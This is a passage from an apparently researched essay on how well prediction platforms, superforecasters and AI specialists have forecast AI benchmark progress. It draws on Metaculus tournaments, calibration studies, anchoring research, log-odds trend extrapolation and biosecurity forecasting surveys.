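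### The Metaculus AI progress tournament

Four benchmarks are too few to establish a platform's usual bias. A larger set comes from a tournament that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned from Metaculus in 2019. Its 111 questions looked from six months to more than six years ahead. By June 2023, 69 had clearly resolved, and an Open Philanthropy analyst checked where each result fell in the Metaculus Prediction's distribution when the question closed. If the forecasts were unbiased, as many results should fall below the 10th percentile as above the 90th, and the rest should be spread evenly between.

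Across all 69 questions, the analyst found no sign of bias. The separate categories gave a different picture.

| Category | Example | Metaculus expected |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Best score on a text or image test | Too little progress |
| Computing power | Total power of the world's 500 top supercomputers | Too much |
| Publications | Number of new papers in a branch of machine learning | Too much |
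| Economic indicators | Market value of technology companies | Slightly too much, possibly by chance |

Errors in opposite directions had cancelled out. The crowd expected too little of AI systems but too much of the hardware and the research literature, so general pessimism about technology cannot explain its benchmark forecasts. Still, some of the other categories are poor measures of AI progress. Many of the top supercomputers run numerical simulations rather than train AI models, and the number of papers in a six-month period depends on conference deadlines. When the crowd expected too much, it often missed by a wide margin, with more results falling below its 10th percentile than between its 10th and 50th.

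Metaculus scored these questions on a logarithmic scale where higher is better and a forecast that treats every value as equally likely gets zero. The average score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on the site, and about 70% of forecasts scored above zero. That percentage is better than it looks, because even someone who knew the exact odds for the sum of two dice would score above zero on only two-thirds of throws. Many of the tournament's questions also closed more than a year before they resolved, which is unusual on Metaculus and puts them at a disadvantage in the comparison with the rest of the site.

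The number of forecasters made no measurable difference to accuracy, but each question had between 25 and 100, which may already be past the point where extra people help. Accuracy also did not fall on questions that closed longer before they resolved. That comparison was mainly between horizons of less than a year and about two years, so it offers little guidance about forecasts for 2040.

Top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts took part in an earlier contest on the site, held in late 2019 and early 2020. They averaged 1.77 on its 11 resolved numerical questions, far above the later tournament's 0.70 on the same scale. That fits the finding that selected crowds do better, but the contests asked different questions, and the later set may just have been harder.

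### Metaculus's own review of its AI questions

Metaculus published an analysis of its AI forecasts in 2023, after a critic calculated a Brier score of 0.237 for a small set of its AI questions and called the forecasts little better than chance. The analysis covered every resolved AI question on the site, 64 with yes-or-no answers and 88 with numerical ones.

| Forecast | Yes-or-no questions (Brier score) | Numerical questions (CRPS) |
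|---|---|---|
| Community Prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| No knowledge | 0.25 | 0.172 |

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends the Brier score to numerical questions. It treats a forecast as a set of yes-or-no forecasts, such as whether the benchmark score will be below 40%, below 41% and so on, and averages their Brier scores. Lower scores are better. Both Metaculus forecasts clearly beat the "no knowledge" forecast, which assigns 50% to yes-or-no questions and an equal chance to every value on numerical ones.

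A score of 0.207 is also better than it may seem. If an event has a true probability p, even a forecaster who knows p can expect a Brier score of p(1 − p), which is 0.21 when p is 30%. When Metaculus simulated outcomes assuming the crowd's probabilities on all 64 questions were exactly right, the crowd still scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time.

So the platform's forecasts contained real information about AI, which is consistent with the finding that it underestimated benchmarks. The two analyses share many questions, because Metaculus included the tournament in its sample. The average covers AI capabilities, but also company funding, new laws, export bans and the popularity of research topics. Metaculus warns that a good record across all of these does not guarantee accuracy on any particular AI question.

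### Olympiad gold and FrontierMath

Metaculus forecasts have since been wrong in both directions, as two questions with results from 2025 show. After Minerva's result in mid-2022, Metaculus forecasters shortened their expected wait for an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad from about ten years to about seven. Their new date, around 2029, was slightly earlier than the XPT experts' median. AI systems reached the gold standard in July 2025, so the forecasters had responded to the jump in MATH scores but revised their date too little.

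On FrontierMath, by contrast, the median of the first 15 Metaculus forecasters was 25 points too high. Every question in the earlier tournament had more forecasters than this, and people who rush to answer a new question about AI may be unusually enthusiastic. The forecasts were also made at the start of the year, so they don't reflect a platform's main advantage, which is that members can correct their forecasts later. This case shows that a new question's median is not necessarily the considered view of a large crowd, and that platform forecasts about AI don't always need adjusting upwards.

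### Calibration across a million forecasts

In October 2026, the psychologist Michael Gilead and colleagues at Tel Aviv University published the largest test of collective forecasts so far, in *PNAS*. They gathered 1,014,122 forecasts over ten years from Metaculus and three markets, Polymarket, Kalshi and Manifold. Their main result, which Tabarrok (2026) welcomes in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, is that the forecasts were well calibrated overall. This held on all four platforms and in many of the twelve subject areas.

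*Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), NEWSru.co.il's Russian-language account of the study, reports that the platforms gave too much probability to events in technology, military conflict and international relations, and too little to events in elections. Overall, the forecasts were already well calibrated after the first quarter of a contract's life. They became more accurate later, mainly because people got better at telling which events would happen.

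The technology result is consistent with the evidence that platforms expected too little of AI benchmarks, because technology is a broad category that can include product launches, company deals and new gadgets that arrive late. The Metaculus tournament showed that a crowd can expect too much of some parts of a field and too little of others. Lowering every AI forecast because platforms overestimate "technology" would have made the 2022 forecasts for MATH and MMLU even less accurate.

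A common finding about markets would mislead in the same way. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), a study of how calibration differs between subjects, cites earlier research in which traders paid too much for contracts on unlikely events, especially those far in the future. Correcting for this means lowering small probabilities, but the Hypermind forecasters' small probabilities on MATH were already much too low.

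A platform can be almost perfectly calibrated overall and still forecast capability jumps badly, because few of its questions concern them. For example, a platform might give a 10% chance to each of 1,000 events. Of these, 990 concern sport, politics and business, and 99 of them happen. The other ten concern whether AI will pass some difficult threshold, and it does so in five cases. Overall, 10.4% of the events happen, close to the forecast of 10%. On the AI questions, however, the true rate is five times the forecast, and the platform's Brier score is 0.41, much worse than the 0.25 it would get by answering 50% every time.

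Hypermind's record may be a real example. Its own accuracy report, *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi* (Servan-Schreiber, 2026), gives an average calibration error of less than one percentage point over 1,141 markets since 2014. The report covers markets, whereas Steinhardt's contest asked for distributions, so the two records concern different kinds of forecast. But even if Hypermind had included Steinhardt's few questions, they would hardly have changed the average.

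Decker (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, objects to judging markets by calibration, because a market that gave every sports team a 50% chance of winning would be well calibrated, and prefers the Brier score. For someone choosing a source of AI forecasts, the useful record is therefore the platform's score on past benchmark questions alone, together with the number of results that fell above its forecast ranges and the number that fell below.

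## Anchoring on past rates of progress

When researchers, superforecasters and traders got AI benchmark forecasts wrong, their forecasts were usually too low. One possible cause is anchoring, which means staying too close to a starting figure, such as the current score or a past rate of progress. Anchoring could also make tenure affect forecasts, because someone who has worked in AI for 15 years remembers more slow years than someone who joined three years ago.

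### Three errors that look alike

Suppose the best score on a benchmark took four years to rise from 1% to 2%, then rose to 5% in the past year. The table gives four forecasts for the next three years.

| Method | In 1 year | In 2 years | In 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume no change | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Add 3 points a year (a straight line) | 8% | 11% | 14% |
| Repeat the average log-odds step of the past five years | 7% | 9% | 12% |
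| Repeat last year's log-odds step | 12% | 26% | 47% |

If the score reaches 47%, every method but the last misses by more than 30 points. The forecasts of 14% and 12% come from different mistakes, though no one could tell from the numbers alone. The straight line measures the latest trend on the wrong scale, while the five-year average uses a suitable scale but gives too much weight to years of slower progress.

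These forecasting methods can err in different directions. A straight line is too high near the top of the curve. After scores of 80% and 90%, it gives 100%, while an equal step in log-odds gives 95%. A long-run average rate of progress is too high after progress has slowed. A forecast that stays near the current score is too low whenever scores rise.

### Experiments on anchoring

Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, describe anchoring as starting from an initial value and adjusting it too little. In one experiment, they spun a wheel of fortune, asked subjects whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25% among people whose wheel stopped at 10 and 45% among those whose wheel stopped at 65. Paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the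 effect.

People can also anchor on a figure they worked out themselves. High-school students had five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from one to eight. Those who saw the numbers in ascending order gave a median estimate of 512, and those who saw them in descending order gave 2,250. The correct answer is 40,320. The students probably multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted upwards. A forecaster might similarly work out next year's benchmark score and add something for later years.

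*The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* says that people adjust until they reach a plausible estimate, and reports two sets of experiments in which they adjusted too little from starting values they came up with themselves. Someone who starts from a score of 5% and thinks anything from 10% to 50% is plausible may therefore stop near 10%.

Anchoring can also make ranges too narrow. Tversky and Kahneman cite studies in which people gave ranges that should have contained the true value 98% of the time, but about 30% of the true values fell outside them. They suggest that people start from their best estimate and adjust too little in either direction. When people instead gave the odds that a quantity exceeded a given number, their odds were too cautious. A forecaster might therefore leave a capability jump out of an 80% range but still give it a reasonable probability when asked about it directly.

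Experience in research does not seem to remove such biases. Tversky and Kahneman report that people with extensive statistical training make similar mistakes when they judge intuitively, although their examples concern neglected base rates and small samples rather than anchoring. They also argue that years of practice may not help, because people rarely group their past predictions by the probability they gave and so don't notice that, say, only half of the events they called 90% likely have happened. These points apply to experience in general and are not specific to AI.

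A forecast near a benchmark's current score is not proof of anchoring. The current score is evidence about next year's score, and a good forecaster should stay fairly close to it when progress is slow. The number on the wheel, by contrast, had no connection with the United Nations, so any influence it had was an error.

### Why exponential growth looks slower than it is

A quantity grows exponentially if it is multiplied by the same factor in each period. The lower part of an S-curve is close to exponential. When the score p is small, 1 − p is close to 1, so the log-odds are close to the logarithm of p. Errors about exponential growth therefore matter most for new, difficult benchmarks with low scores.

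In *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, Wagenaar and Timmers tested 128 psychology students in the Netherlands. Some saw three numbers, such as 3, 20 and 148. Others saw five or seven numbers that followed the same curve from 3 to 148. All had 20 seconds to estimate the value the series would reach if it continued for the same number of years again. The correct answer was about 8,100. According to the researchers' fitted curves, the typical answer was about 780 for students who saw three numbers, 440 for those who saw five and 320 for those who saw seven.

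Showing people more points on the same growth curve made their answers worse, as Wagenaar and Timmers had predicted. They thought people judge growth from the differences between neighbouring numbers, which shrink when the curve has more points. Similarly, a researcher who has followed every small improvement on a benchmark might expect less progress than someone who has seen only two widely spaced results. However, the number of years the data supposedly covered made no significant difference, so the experiment does not show that a longer history in itself makes forecasts worse.

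Later studies found the same bias in other settings. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) asked 521 people to extend trends in scatterplots. Participants extended straight lines accurately but consistently underestimated noisy exponential growth, whether they pointed to a position or gave a number. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, participants estimated the number of coronavirus cases on each of five days in March 2020. Their estimates formed almost a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and understated the growth by 45.7%. These days had already passed, so the error did not depend on a belief that the epidemic would slow.

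Technical training does not reliably protect people from exponential growth bias. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* notes that researchers have found the bias even in people with an advanced education in mathematics.

Presenting the same growth differently does help people estimate it. *Intuition and exponential growth* told one group that infections were growing by 26% a day and another that they doubled every three days. Both groups should have estimated close to one million infections, but the median estimate was 15,000 in the first group and 256,000 in the second. The share of people who showed the bias was 90% in the first group and 67% in the second. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* found that people also made much smaller errors with falling series than with rising ones. A benchmark score can be turned into a falling series by counting how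 many problems an AI system attempts for each one it solves. In the example, this number fell from 50 to 20, and the same proportional fall would take it to eight. Whether this would improve forecasts of AI is untested.

Todd says this error is one reason his own forecasts were low. He had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is the same "size" as a rise from 10% to 20%, rather than from 10% to 12%. In log-odds, the two doublings are rises of 0.71 and 0.81, so treating doublings as equal works well at low scores. It fails at higher scores, where doubling from 40% to 80% is a rise of 1.79.

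### Extending a trend in log-odds

If L stands for a score's log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), a forecaster extends the trend by repeating last year's step for each year ahead:

L(k years ahead) = L(now) + k × [L(now) − L(last year)]

The formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−L)) converts the resulting log-odds, L, back into a score, p. Scores of 2% and 5% have log-odds of −3.89 and −2.94, which differ by 0.95. Three more steps of the same size give −2.00, −1.05 and −0.10, which are the table's 12%, 26% and 47%. The forecaster can get the same scores without logarithms. The odds of solving a problem rose from 1 to 49 to 1 to 19, a factor of about 2.58, and the forecaster multiplies them by that factor each year.

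One reason to use the log-odds scale comes from a standard model of test results, which Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses to combine mathematics benchmarks. In this model, an AI system of ability θ has a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))) of correctly answering a question of difficulty b, where a measures how sharply the question separates strong systems from weak ones. The log-odds of a correct answer are then a(θ − b), so they rise by a constant amount each year if ability does.

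That is exactly true for a single question and roughly true for a benchmark whose questions are about equally hard. When the difficulty varies widely, the score rises more gradually, because systems solve the easy questions early and the hard ones much later. FrontierMath's difficulty varies this way, with roughly a quarter of its problems at undergraduate level, half at graduate level and a quarter at research level, according to Epoch AI.

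The method is also very sensitive to small errors in low scores. If last year's score had been 3% instead of 2%, the forecast for the third year would be 21% instead of 47%. If it had been 1%, the forecast would be 88%. On a benchmark of 100 problems, solving one more or one fewer last year would be enough to change the forecast this much.

Errors in a test's marking key affect later forecasts more than early ones. If a tenth of the answers in the key are wrong, the highest achievable score is about 90%, and the forecaster should replace 1 − p with 0.9 − p. The early forecasts hardly change, becoming 12%, 25% and 45%, but the fifth-year forecast is 79% instead of 86%. Multiple-choice tests need a similar correction for low scores, because guessing among four options scores 25%.

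A benchmark's ceiling can be hard to identify. On SWE-Bench Verified, the programming benchmark in AI Digest's survey, some respondents forecast about 90%, arguing that scores climb quickly on the steep part of an S-curve, but the result was 80.9%. Epoch AI doubts that faulty questions explain the shortfall, because other analyses put their share at 5% to 10%, and models had between them solved 87% of the problems. The forecasts may have been too high partly because several respondents started from the 72% that OpenAI announced for o3. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, rejected that figure because it was based on five attempts at each problem. Under the survey's rule of one attempt, the best score in December 2024 was 62%.

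A change of method can make progress depart completely from its past trend. On Epoch AI's own tests, the best FrontierMath score was 2% before o3 and 18.7% with it, a rise of 2.4 in log-odds within about a month. The score then rose by 1.1 in log-odds during 2025, to 40.7%, and by 3.1 in the first nine months of 2026, to 94%. Repeating the 2025 rise in log-odds would have given a forecast of 67% for the end of 2026, and repeating it in percentage points would have given 63%. The log-odds forecast was slightly better, but choosing the right scale would have corrected only a small part of the error.

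Limits on AI performance can become outdated for the same reason. Epoch AI's *AI in math* gave a 70% limit on FrontierMath, but it applied only to the models of October 2025, and later models exceeded it.

### How much of the past to use

Averaging over many years can be reasonable, because averages over fewer years are noisier. A toy model with invented numbers shows the trade-off. Suppose that AI progressed by 1 unit a year for 12 years and then by 2 units a year for the last three. Measured annual progress varies randomly around this pace, with a standard deviation of 0.9. To estimate the current pace, a veteran averages all 15 years and a newer entrant averages the last three. On average, the veteran's estimate will be (12 × 1 + 3 × 2)/15 = 1.2, and the newer entrant's will be 2.

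Each person's expected squared error is the square of the gap between their average estimate and the true pace, plus the variance of a single year (0.81) divided by the number of years they use. The table also includes someone who forecasts halfway between the two averages.

| Estimate | If the pace really doubled | If the pace never changed |
|---|---|---|
| 15-year average | 0.69 | 0.05 |
| 3-year average | 0.27 | 0.27 |
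| Halfway between them | 0.27 | 0.11 |

If q is the probability that the pace really changed, the veteran's expected error is 0.69q + 0.05(1 − q). This is larger than the newer entrant's 0.27 when q is above about one third, so the newer entrant's short memory helps only when a real change is fairly likely.

The threshold depends heavily on the noise. If the standard deviation were half as large, the short memory would forecast better once the probability of a change exceeded about 8%. If the standard deviation were above 1.55, the long memory would forecast better even if the change were certain, because three years would be too few to measure the new pace.

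With these numbers, forecasting halfway is as accurate as the short memory after a real change and much more accurate if nothing changed. It does better than the long memory whenever the probability of a change is above about 11%. With less noise, the short memory would do better than the halfway forecast after a real change.

The model treats memory and tenure as the same thing, but a veteran can choose to ignore the years before a change, and a newer entrant can look up old results. Forecasters also cannot average 15 years of scores on a typical benchmark, because scores tend to reach the maximum within one to three years, according to Epoch AI. Veterans are more likely to have a general sense of how fast the field moves, which may be harder to correct than a set of scores.

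### The change of pace in 2024

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, to follow progress over longer periods. Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines to the scores of the 17 models that set a new record on the index between December 2021 and December 2025. In the best fit, the index rose by 8.3 points a year before 8 April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year after.

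The speed-up is better established than its size or date. The 90% interval for its size is 1.3 to 3.1 times the earlier pace, and the interval for its date is March 2023 to August 2024. When the analysts resampled the data, two lines fitted better than one in 80% to 90% of cases, depending on how heavily they penalised the extra complexity. They did not test whether progress had accelerated gradually.

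*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* tested this by fitting eight kinds of curve to early data and comparing how well each predicted later results, which is closer to what forecasters do. It found strong evidence of a speed-up on three of four measures. The best predictions came from fitting one line to reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, and another to other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves predicted the later results almost as well, so the current growth rate remains uncertain. In a more recent fit, Epoch AI estimates that reasoning models improve by 14 index points a year and other models by 6.

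The fourth measure, a machine-learning test called WeirdML, showed no speed-up. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. The analysts also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models. The other three measures concentrate on mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers automatically and developers can easily train models on the results. Forecasters should be more cautious about assuming the same speed-up for work that is harder to check.

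The change is similar in size to the doubling in the toy model, but its timing also matters. Suppose the earlier pace of 8.3 points a year had held for many years. At the start of 2025, the true pace was over 15 points a year, but a three-year average would have been about 10 and a 15-year average about 9. Both would have been far too low, because progress was slow for most of even the newer entrant's three years. By the end of 2026, the three-year average would be about 15 and the 15-year average still below 10. If memory length affects AI forecasts in this way, the gap between veterans and newer entrants should have been small in early 2025 and should be much larger now.

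Relying only on the most recent progress would not have solved the problem. On Epoch AI's latest figures, the best index score in mid-December 2024 was 142.7, 16.5 points higher than a year earlier. Another year at that pace would have given 159, while the average pace over the 21 months since GPT-4 would have given 152. The actual score in December 2025 was 155, between the two forecasts. Nobody could have made these exact calculations at the time, because Epoch AI has since re-estimated the scores using later results.

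Todd faced this choice in early 2025. He writes that it was unclear whether the faster trend would continue or progress would return to its earlier pace, and that his forecasts were often halfway between the two. In the toy model this is a sensible response to uncertainty, so his low forecasts are not evidence that he reasoned badly. By the end of 2025 he was basing his forecasts on the faster trend, and he reports that they became more accurate.

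But forecasting halfway between 8.3 and 15.5 gives 11.9, about a quarter below the true pace, which is too little to explain all of Todd's error. He forecast 23% on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro for the end of 2026, and by his account AI had reached 53% a year before that date. An error that large probably also came from his thinking in percentage points, or from the benchmark rising faster than the index. He says he also gave too little weight to further acceleration.

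### Before and after o3

AI Digest's survey is close to a natural experiment because OpenAI announced o3 while it was open, from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Epoch AI reports that the median FrontierMath forecast was about 30 points too low before the announcement and about 10 points too high after it. The result was 40.7%, which implies medians of roughly 11% and 51%. Binksmith and colleagues point out that o3's announced score of 24% had already passed the earlier median a year before the date being forecast.

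The early respondents expected the score to rise about fivefold in a year, so they did not simply anchor on 2%. In log-odds, they expected a rise of 1.8, and the actual rise was 3.5. Their forecasts were too low because they missed a change of method that few people outside OpenAI could have known about and that a trend drawn through earlier scores would not have revealed.

Epoch AI attributes the later forecasts to a slight overreaction to o3. The analyst who wrote up the results admits to the same mistake, having expected in May 2025 that the score would clearly exceed 50% by the end of the year. However, much of the overshoot may have come from the survey's starting figure of 24%, which was higher than the 18.7% o3 scored on Epoch AI's tests. The later respondents expected the score's log-odds to rise by about 1.2, close to the rise of 1.1 on Epoch AI's tests. If they had expected the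 same rise from 18.7%, their median forecast would have been about 43%, only two points too high.

The same check explains part of the error on Cybench, the cybersecurity benchmark. The survey gave 35% as the best score because the organisers did not know that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% with OpenAI's o1. Applying the respondents' expected rise to 45% would have given a forecast of 71% instead of 62%, which accounts for about nine of the 20 points by which their forecast was too low. In both cases the respondents seem to have adjusted reasonably from a poor starting figure, whereas anchoring means adjusting too little.

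Many respondents who explained their revenue forecasts in writing expected AI companies' revenue to grow two- or threefold in a year, but it grew about 4.8-fold. They expected exponential growth but wrongly assumed that a past growth rate would continue. Past rates can still be a good guide. On RE-Bench, the set of machine-learning problems, the respondents who relied most on past rates of improvement tended to forecast between 0.9 and 1.2, and the result was 1.13. In the 2022 tournament, a rule that simply extended the trend did at least as well as individual forecasters.

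### Whether veterans anchor more

No published study appears to have tested whether people with longer careers in AI anchor more on past progress. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, time in the field had no significant effect on expected dates, which is weak evidence against the idea that longer experience leads to later forecasts. But the survey took place before Epoch AI's best estimate of when progress sped up, so the toy model would have predicted little difference between newer and more experienced respondents at that point.

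Binksmith and colleagues came closest to a test. They asked respondents how many years they had worked in AI, and plotted the forecasts for each benchmark by experience and by whether people answered before or after o3 was announced. In the accompanying text, they give no figures for the differences between experience groups and do not examine whether veterans reacted less to o3. Few respondents had more than five years in the field, and different people answered before and after the announcement, so even a full analysis might not detect a moderate effect.

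Researchers could settle the question more directly with an experiment that shows veterans and newer entrants the same invented benchmark, randomly varies its starting score and the length of its history, and measures how far each group's forecasts move. Wagenaar and Timmers did much of this with students, but nobody seems to have repeated it with AI researchers.

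## What specialist knowledge adds and when it misleads

There is little evidence on AI veterans, but psychologists have studied experts in other fields for decades. They have mostly measured the effect of knowing a subject rather than the effect of years spent in it.

### Research on experts outside AI

The best-known study is Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Tetlock asked 284 professional commentators and advisers on politics and economics to give probabilities for future events, then scored their answers. According to IFP, an American think tank, most did little better than chance and no better than "dilettantes", who were experts forecasting outside their own specialities. The study suggests that deep knowledge of a country does little to improve a well-informed person's forecasts, but not that people can forecast without any knowledge. Tetlock also found that experts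 who explained most events with one big idea did worse than those who drew on several. Their long-range forecasts inside their own specialities were especially poor.

Daniel Kahneman had long documented errors of judgement, while Gary Klein had studied firefighters and nurses whose quick decisions were usually good. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that an expert's intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough for present signs to predict what happens next, and the expert must have learned those signs through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Chess players meet both conditions, but people who forecast politics many years ahead meet neither, however long they have been doing it.

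Erik Dane's theory of "cognitive entrenchment" (2010) is more directly about long experience. Dane argued that as people become expert, their ideas about how a field works become more stable, which makes it harder for them to adapt when the field changes. But he expected this effect to be weaker in people who work in fast-changing settings or spend time on other subjects. AI researchers have had to relearn their methods several times, so the theory doesn't clearly predict that veterans will be rigid, though it applies better to those who have stopped following new methods.

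Leech and Yagudin (2022), in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, looked for every study that compared superforecasters with specialists and found surprisingly few, although many people have concluded from forecasting research that superforecasters do better. In the best study, forecasters and health professionals did about equally well. Only one, an unpublished extension of an earlier study, compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters did about 3% better.

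The often-repeated claim that superforecasters beat US intelligence analysts by 30% comes from a study that compared the analysts' internal prediction market with the Good Judgment Project's best method of combining forecasts. That method gave more weight to people with good records and pushed the combined forecast away from 50%, and the researchers picked it after seeing how well many methods had done. Ordinary volunteers trading on their own market did about as well as the analysts, while a plain average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse. None of the methods used superforecasters alone, and Good Judgment has since confirmed that it has no data comparing individual superforecasters with individual analysts. The analysts were also not necessarily domain experts on the questions they answered, since a specialist on East Africa could have traded on the price of the rouble.

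Leech and Yagudin thought that expertise might matter more in machine learning, because predicting what larger models will do requires understanding how models improve with size. They suggested recruiting machine-learning researchers who enjoy forecasting, though they were only 40% confident in this view. The 2022 tournament, which began three months later, moderately supports their view because AI specialists gave higher probabilities than superforecasters to all four AI results.

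### Which conditions AI forecasting meets

AI researchers get prompt feedback on their experiments, so their sense of which training methods will work may well meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions. But a forecast of the best FrontierMath score at the end of next year can be checked only once, more than a year later. Very few researchers have forecast even ten benchmarks a year since 2021, and doing so would have given someone only about 50 results to learn from, many driven by the same few models.

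Benchmark scores often rise in equal steps of log-odds until developers change their methods. Those changes are hard to predict from past cases. A political forecaster can look up how often sitting presidents win re-election, but there have been only a handful of advances like the arrival of reasoning models, and each had different causes.

Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trustworthy intuition therefore favour one-year forecasts of public benchmarks by people who track their accuracy. Hardly anyone has had feedback on forecasts of 2040, so neither a long career nor a good short-range record makes a person's intuition about 2040 trustworthy by those conditions.

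### Three kinds of specialist knowledge

Surveys often use the word "expert" for people who know quite different things. In November 2024, a machine-learning researcher could have explained why models might improve quickly on problems whose answers a computer can check. A mathematician could have judged how hard FrontierMath's problems were for people. A few OpenAI employees probably knew something about how o3 was doing on such problems, though the company did not announce the model until December.

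Knowledge of AI methods helps a forecaster understand the direction and causes of progress. Knowledge of the tested field, such as mathematics, biology or computer security, helps a forecaster judge what a score means, but it can mislead when tasks that are hard for people are easy for models. Knowledge of a company's unreleased work gives an advantage that usually lasts only until the company publishes it. None of this knowledge depends directly on long experience in AI, although people with that experience may have had more chances to acquire it.

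### Reasons that forecasters gave

Epoch AI read the reasons that a few dozen respondents gave for their forecasts in AI Digest's survey for 2025. On Cybench, where the median forecast was 20 points too low, some respondents stressed how difficult the tasks were instead of extending the trend in scores. Past scores were better evidence of how hard the tasks were for models than their difficulty for people. Others expected companies to avoid reporting high scores because these could suggest that a model was good at cyberattacks and bring more scrutiny. This was an outsider's guess about how companies behave, and Epoch AI thinks it lowered the forecasts too much.

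For OSWorld, the test of simple computer chores, people with low forecasts argued that a model would have to combine vision with language, which language models did poorly. People with high forecasts treated the tasks as engineering problems that companies would solve by assigning more staff. Much of the test did not require a graphical screen, though probably few respondents knew this when they answered. Respondents could therefore be right about the weaknesses of language models and still forecast wrongly because they did not know how a model could take the test.

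Forecasters can have good reasons to expect a score to rise and still overestimate how high it will be on a particular date, as happened with SWE-Bench Verified. Respondents cited the steep part of the S-curve, how well programming suited reasoning models, and how hard companies trained their models for this benchmark. Epoch AI's analyst considers all three arguments broadly right, yet the median forecast was seven points too high.

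Some errors had little to do with expertise. The survey's notes on RE-Bench listed a maximum score for each of its seven problems, and these average 1.82. Several people forecast a score above 1.82, probably because they had not used the notes.

Even close familiarity with a benchmark can mislead. The analyst thought 75% would have been a reasonable forecast for FrontierMath in 2025, because models seemed likely to solve most of the problems below research level, but the actual score was 40.7%. The difficulty levels did not reliably predict which problems models could solve, partly because a model can sometimes guess a final answer from an informal argument without working through the whole problem. The score passed 75% in 2026, less than a year later than this reasoning implied.

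### Two specialists, one too fast and one too slow

People who study AI methods full time have forecast both too high and too low on METR's time horizon, the length of software task that a model completes at a given success rate. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had seen good arguments for very fast progress in 2025. If developers greatly expanded reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful answers, the time horizon at 50% success might have reached eight hours by August. Developers did expand it, but no very large jump followed. The time horizon was doubling about every 135 days, compared with about 210 days over the longer record.

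The next forecast was too low. In January 2026, the best measured time horizon was about five hours, and the past trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in AI Digest's survey and now works at METR, forecast 24 hours to allow for faster recent progress, with an 80th percentile of 40. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that by early March METR had estimated about 12 hours for a model that Anthropic released only two and a half months after the previous leader. The estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, but Cotra already considered the January forecast much too conservative.

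If the 12-hour estimate is roughly right, AI passed Greenblatt's eight-hour mark about half a year after the date in the fast scenario. A specialist reasoning about methods can identify a real cause of progress and still expect its effects months too early. If the specialist then returns to the trend, the new forecast may be too slow. Both forecasters gave numbers and publicly reviewed them within months, which gives them feedback that most researchers lack.

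### Biosecurity experts and the virology test

The clearest case of specialists misjudging AI in their own field comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The institute surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 top generalist forecasters. The survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025, according to a TIME story that Wish Pittsburgh reprinted. The experts included heads of leading molecular biology laboratories and researchers at think tanks. More than three-quarters had a doctorate, and 27 knew both biosecurity and laboratory work.

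Participants first estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028, whether by accident or on purpose. They then estimated it again under 13 scenarios in which AI had gained a particular ability, and under others in which governments and companies had taken precautions. One of the abilities was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. Participants also said when they expected AI to gain each ability.

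| Scenario | Median expert's annual risk |
|---|---|
| No condition | 0.3% |
| AI matches the top team on the virology test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median respondent expected AI to match the top team only after 2030. The institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio then tested OpenAI's o3 and found that it had matched the top team by April 2025, within months of the survey, so the forecast was at least five years too late. The experts also estimated that this ability would make a human-caused epidemic five times as likely, so by forecasting it too late they missed a reason to act sooner.

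The superforecasters expected a similar wait, so the result does not show that generalists would have been a better choice. It also does not show that the experts misunderstood biology. They knew how much skill it takes to rescue a failed experiment, but most had no special knowledge of how quickly reasoning models were improving. The test is written, and doing well on it is different from doing laboratory work.

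### A laboratory trial with the opposite result

A later trial tested whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work, and most forecasters overestimated how much it would help. Active Site, a non-profit, recruited 153 novices and gave them eight weeks, the necessary materials and very little instruction. They had to keep human cells alive over several generations, assemble DNA and produce a harmless virus. Half could use only the internet, while the others could also use several AI models from mid-2025, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed.

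*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports the predictions of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists about what share of novices would complete all three tasks.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters' median | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% |
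| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

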